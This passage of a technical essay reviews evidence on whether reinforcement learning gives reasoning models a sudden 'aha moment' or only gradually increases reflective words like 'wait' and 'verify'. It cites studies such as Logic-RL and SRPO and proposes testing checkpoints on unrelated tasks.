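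R1-Zero's reflection looks less like a new ability when its starting model is examined. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports how DeepSeek-V3-Base answered 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, before any reinforcement learning. The model already wrote "aha" and "wait" and proposed to verify its work. R1-Zero did this more often on the same questions, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. The sudden appearance of a word is therefore compatible with a gradual change in the behaviour it expresses.

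Work on models that handle images and text reached a similar result. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) found "aha" expressions in Qwen2.5-VL before reinforcement learning. They were almost twice as frequent in MM-EUREKA, which was trained with reinforcement learning, but the answers that contained them were correct only 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. Reflection may still be useful, because a model may reconsider most often on hard problems, where its accuracy would be low even if reconsidering helped. But the result shows that counting such expressions is a poor way to tell when reasoning improved.

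Studies that followed reflective language through training mostly found gradual change. In *Logic-RL* (2025), the frequency of words such as "check" and "verify" rose slowly over the first 1,800 steps, with no jump. The model already showed some self-reflection, exploration and verification by step 10. In *SRPO* (2025), reflection, correction and backtracking were rare early in training and also increased gradually. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a finding of self-reflection at "epoch 0", before training had begun.

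These curves resemble the first row of the reinforcement learning table, where the behaviour is common enough at the start for rewards to strengthen it immediately. They give little support to the idea that a reasoning core appears after a long wait. The resemblance is only qualitative, because the table tracks success on a problem and the studies count words.

Attempts to reproduce the "aha moment" also gave conflicting results. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports one in a vision model with 2 billion parameters and compares it with other replications. Two of the projects compared started from the same model, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, but the paper credits only one of them with an aha moment. The difference may come from the training setups, or the teams may have applied different standards. Researchers could tell which if they defined an aha moment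 by how often a specified behaviour occurs and measured that frequency in the starting model and at every training step.

Some evidence still points the other way. *Inherited, Not Invented* cites Tang and colleagues (2026), who report that self-verification and other behaviours emerge when reinforcement learning starts directly from a pretrained model with about a trillion parameters. But they do not report how often the starting model already used the marker words. *Inherited, Not Invented* also re-examines an often-cited example in which a model trained with DAPO, another reinforcement learning method, began to write "wait a moment", and considers it an isolated case given the rates it measured. A behaviour absent from the starting model would be a more interesting test, because the simple calculation allows a long plateau and an apparent jump in that case.

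Reinforcement learning can produce abrupt transitions, as it did in Elliott and colleagues' grid-world agent. But that agent learned a single small task, so its transitions are not evidence about skills that carry over between domains.

There is less evidence on how far the reasoning gains spread. Byrnes says that training OpenAI's o1 and similar models on problems with known answers improved their performance on new problems in science and mathematics. He had also heard, but was unsure, that the models did not improve at poetry and even got slightly worse. If so, the training strengthened methods that suit problems with checkable answers more than it built a core for every domain. The poetry claim is second-hand and concerns early reasoning models, and later ones may behave differently.

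Counting reflective words in a model's answers to its training problems cannot show whether a general reasoning core has formed, because the model can pick up a useful habit on those problems without improving at anything else. A more direct test would be to save checkpoints often during reinforcement learning on mathematics alone and score each one on unrelated tasks such as planning, law or interpreting experiments. If a general core formed, performance on those tasks should rise within the same few steps, on continuous measures as well as pass-or-fail scores.
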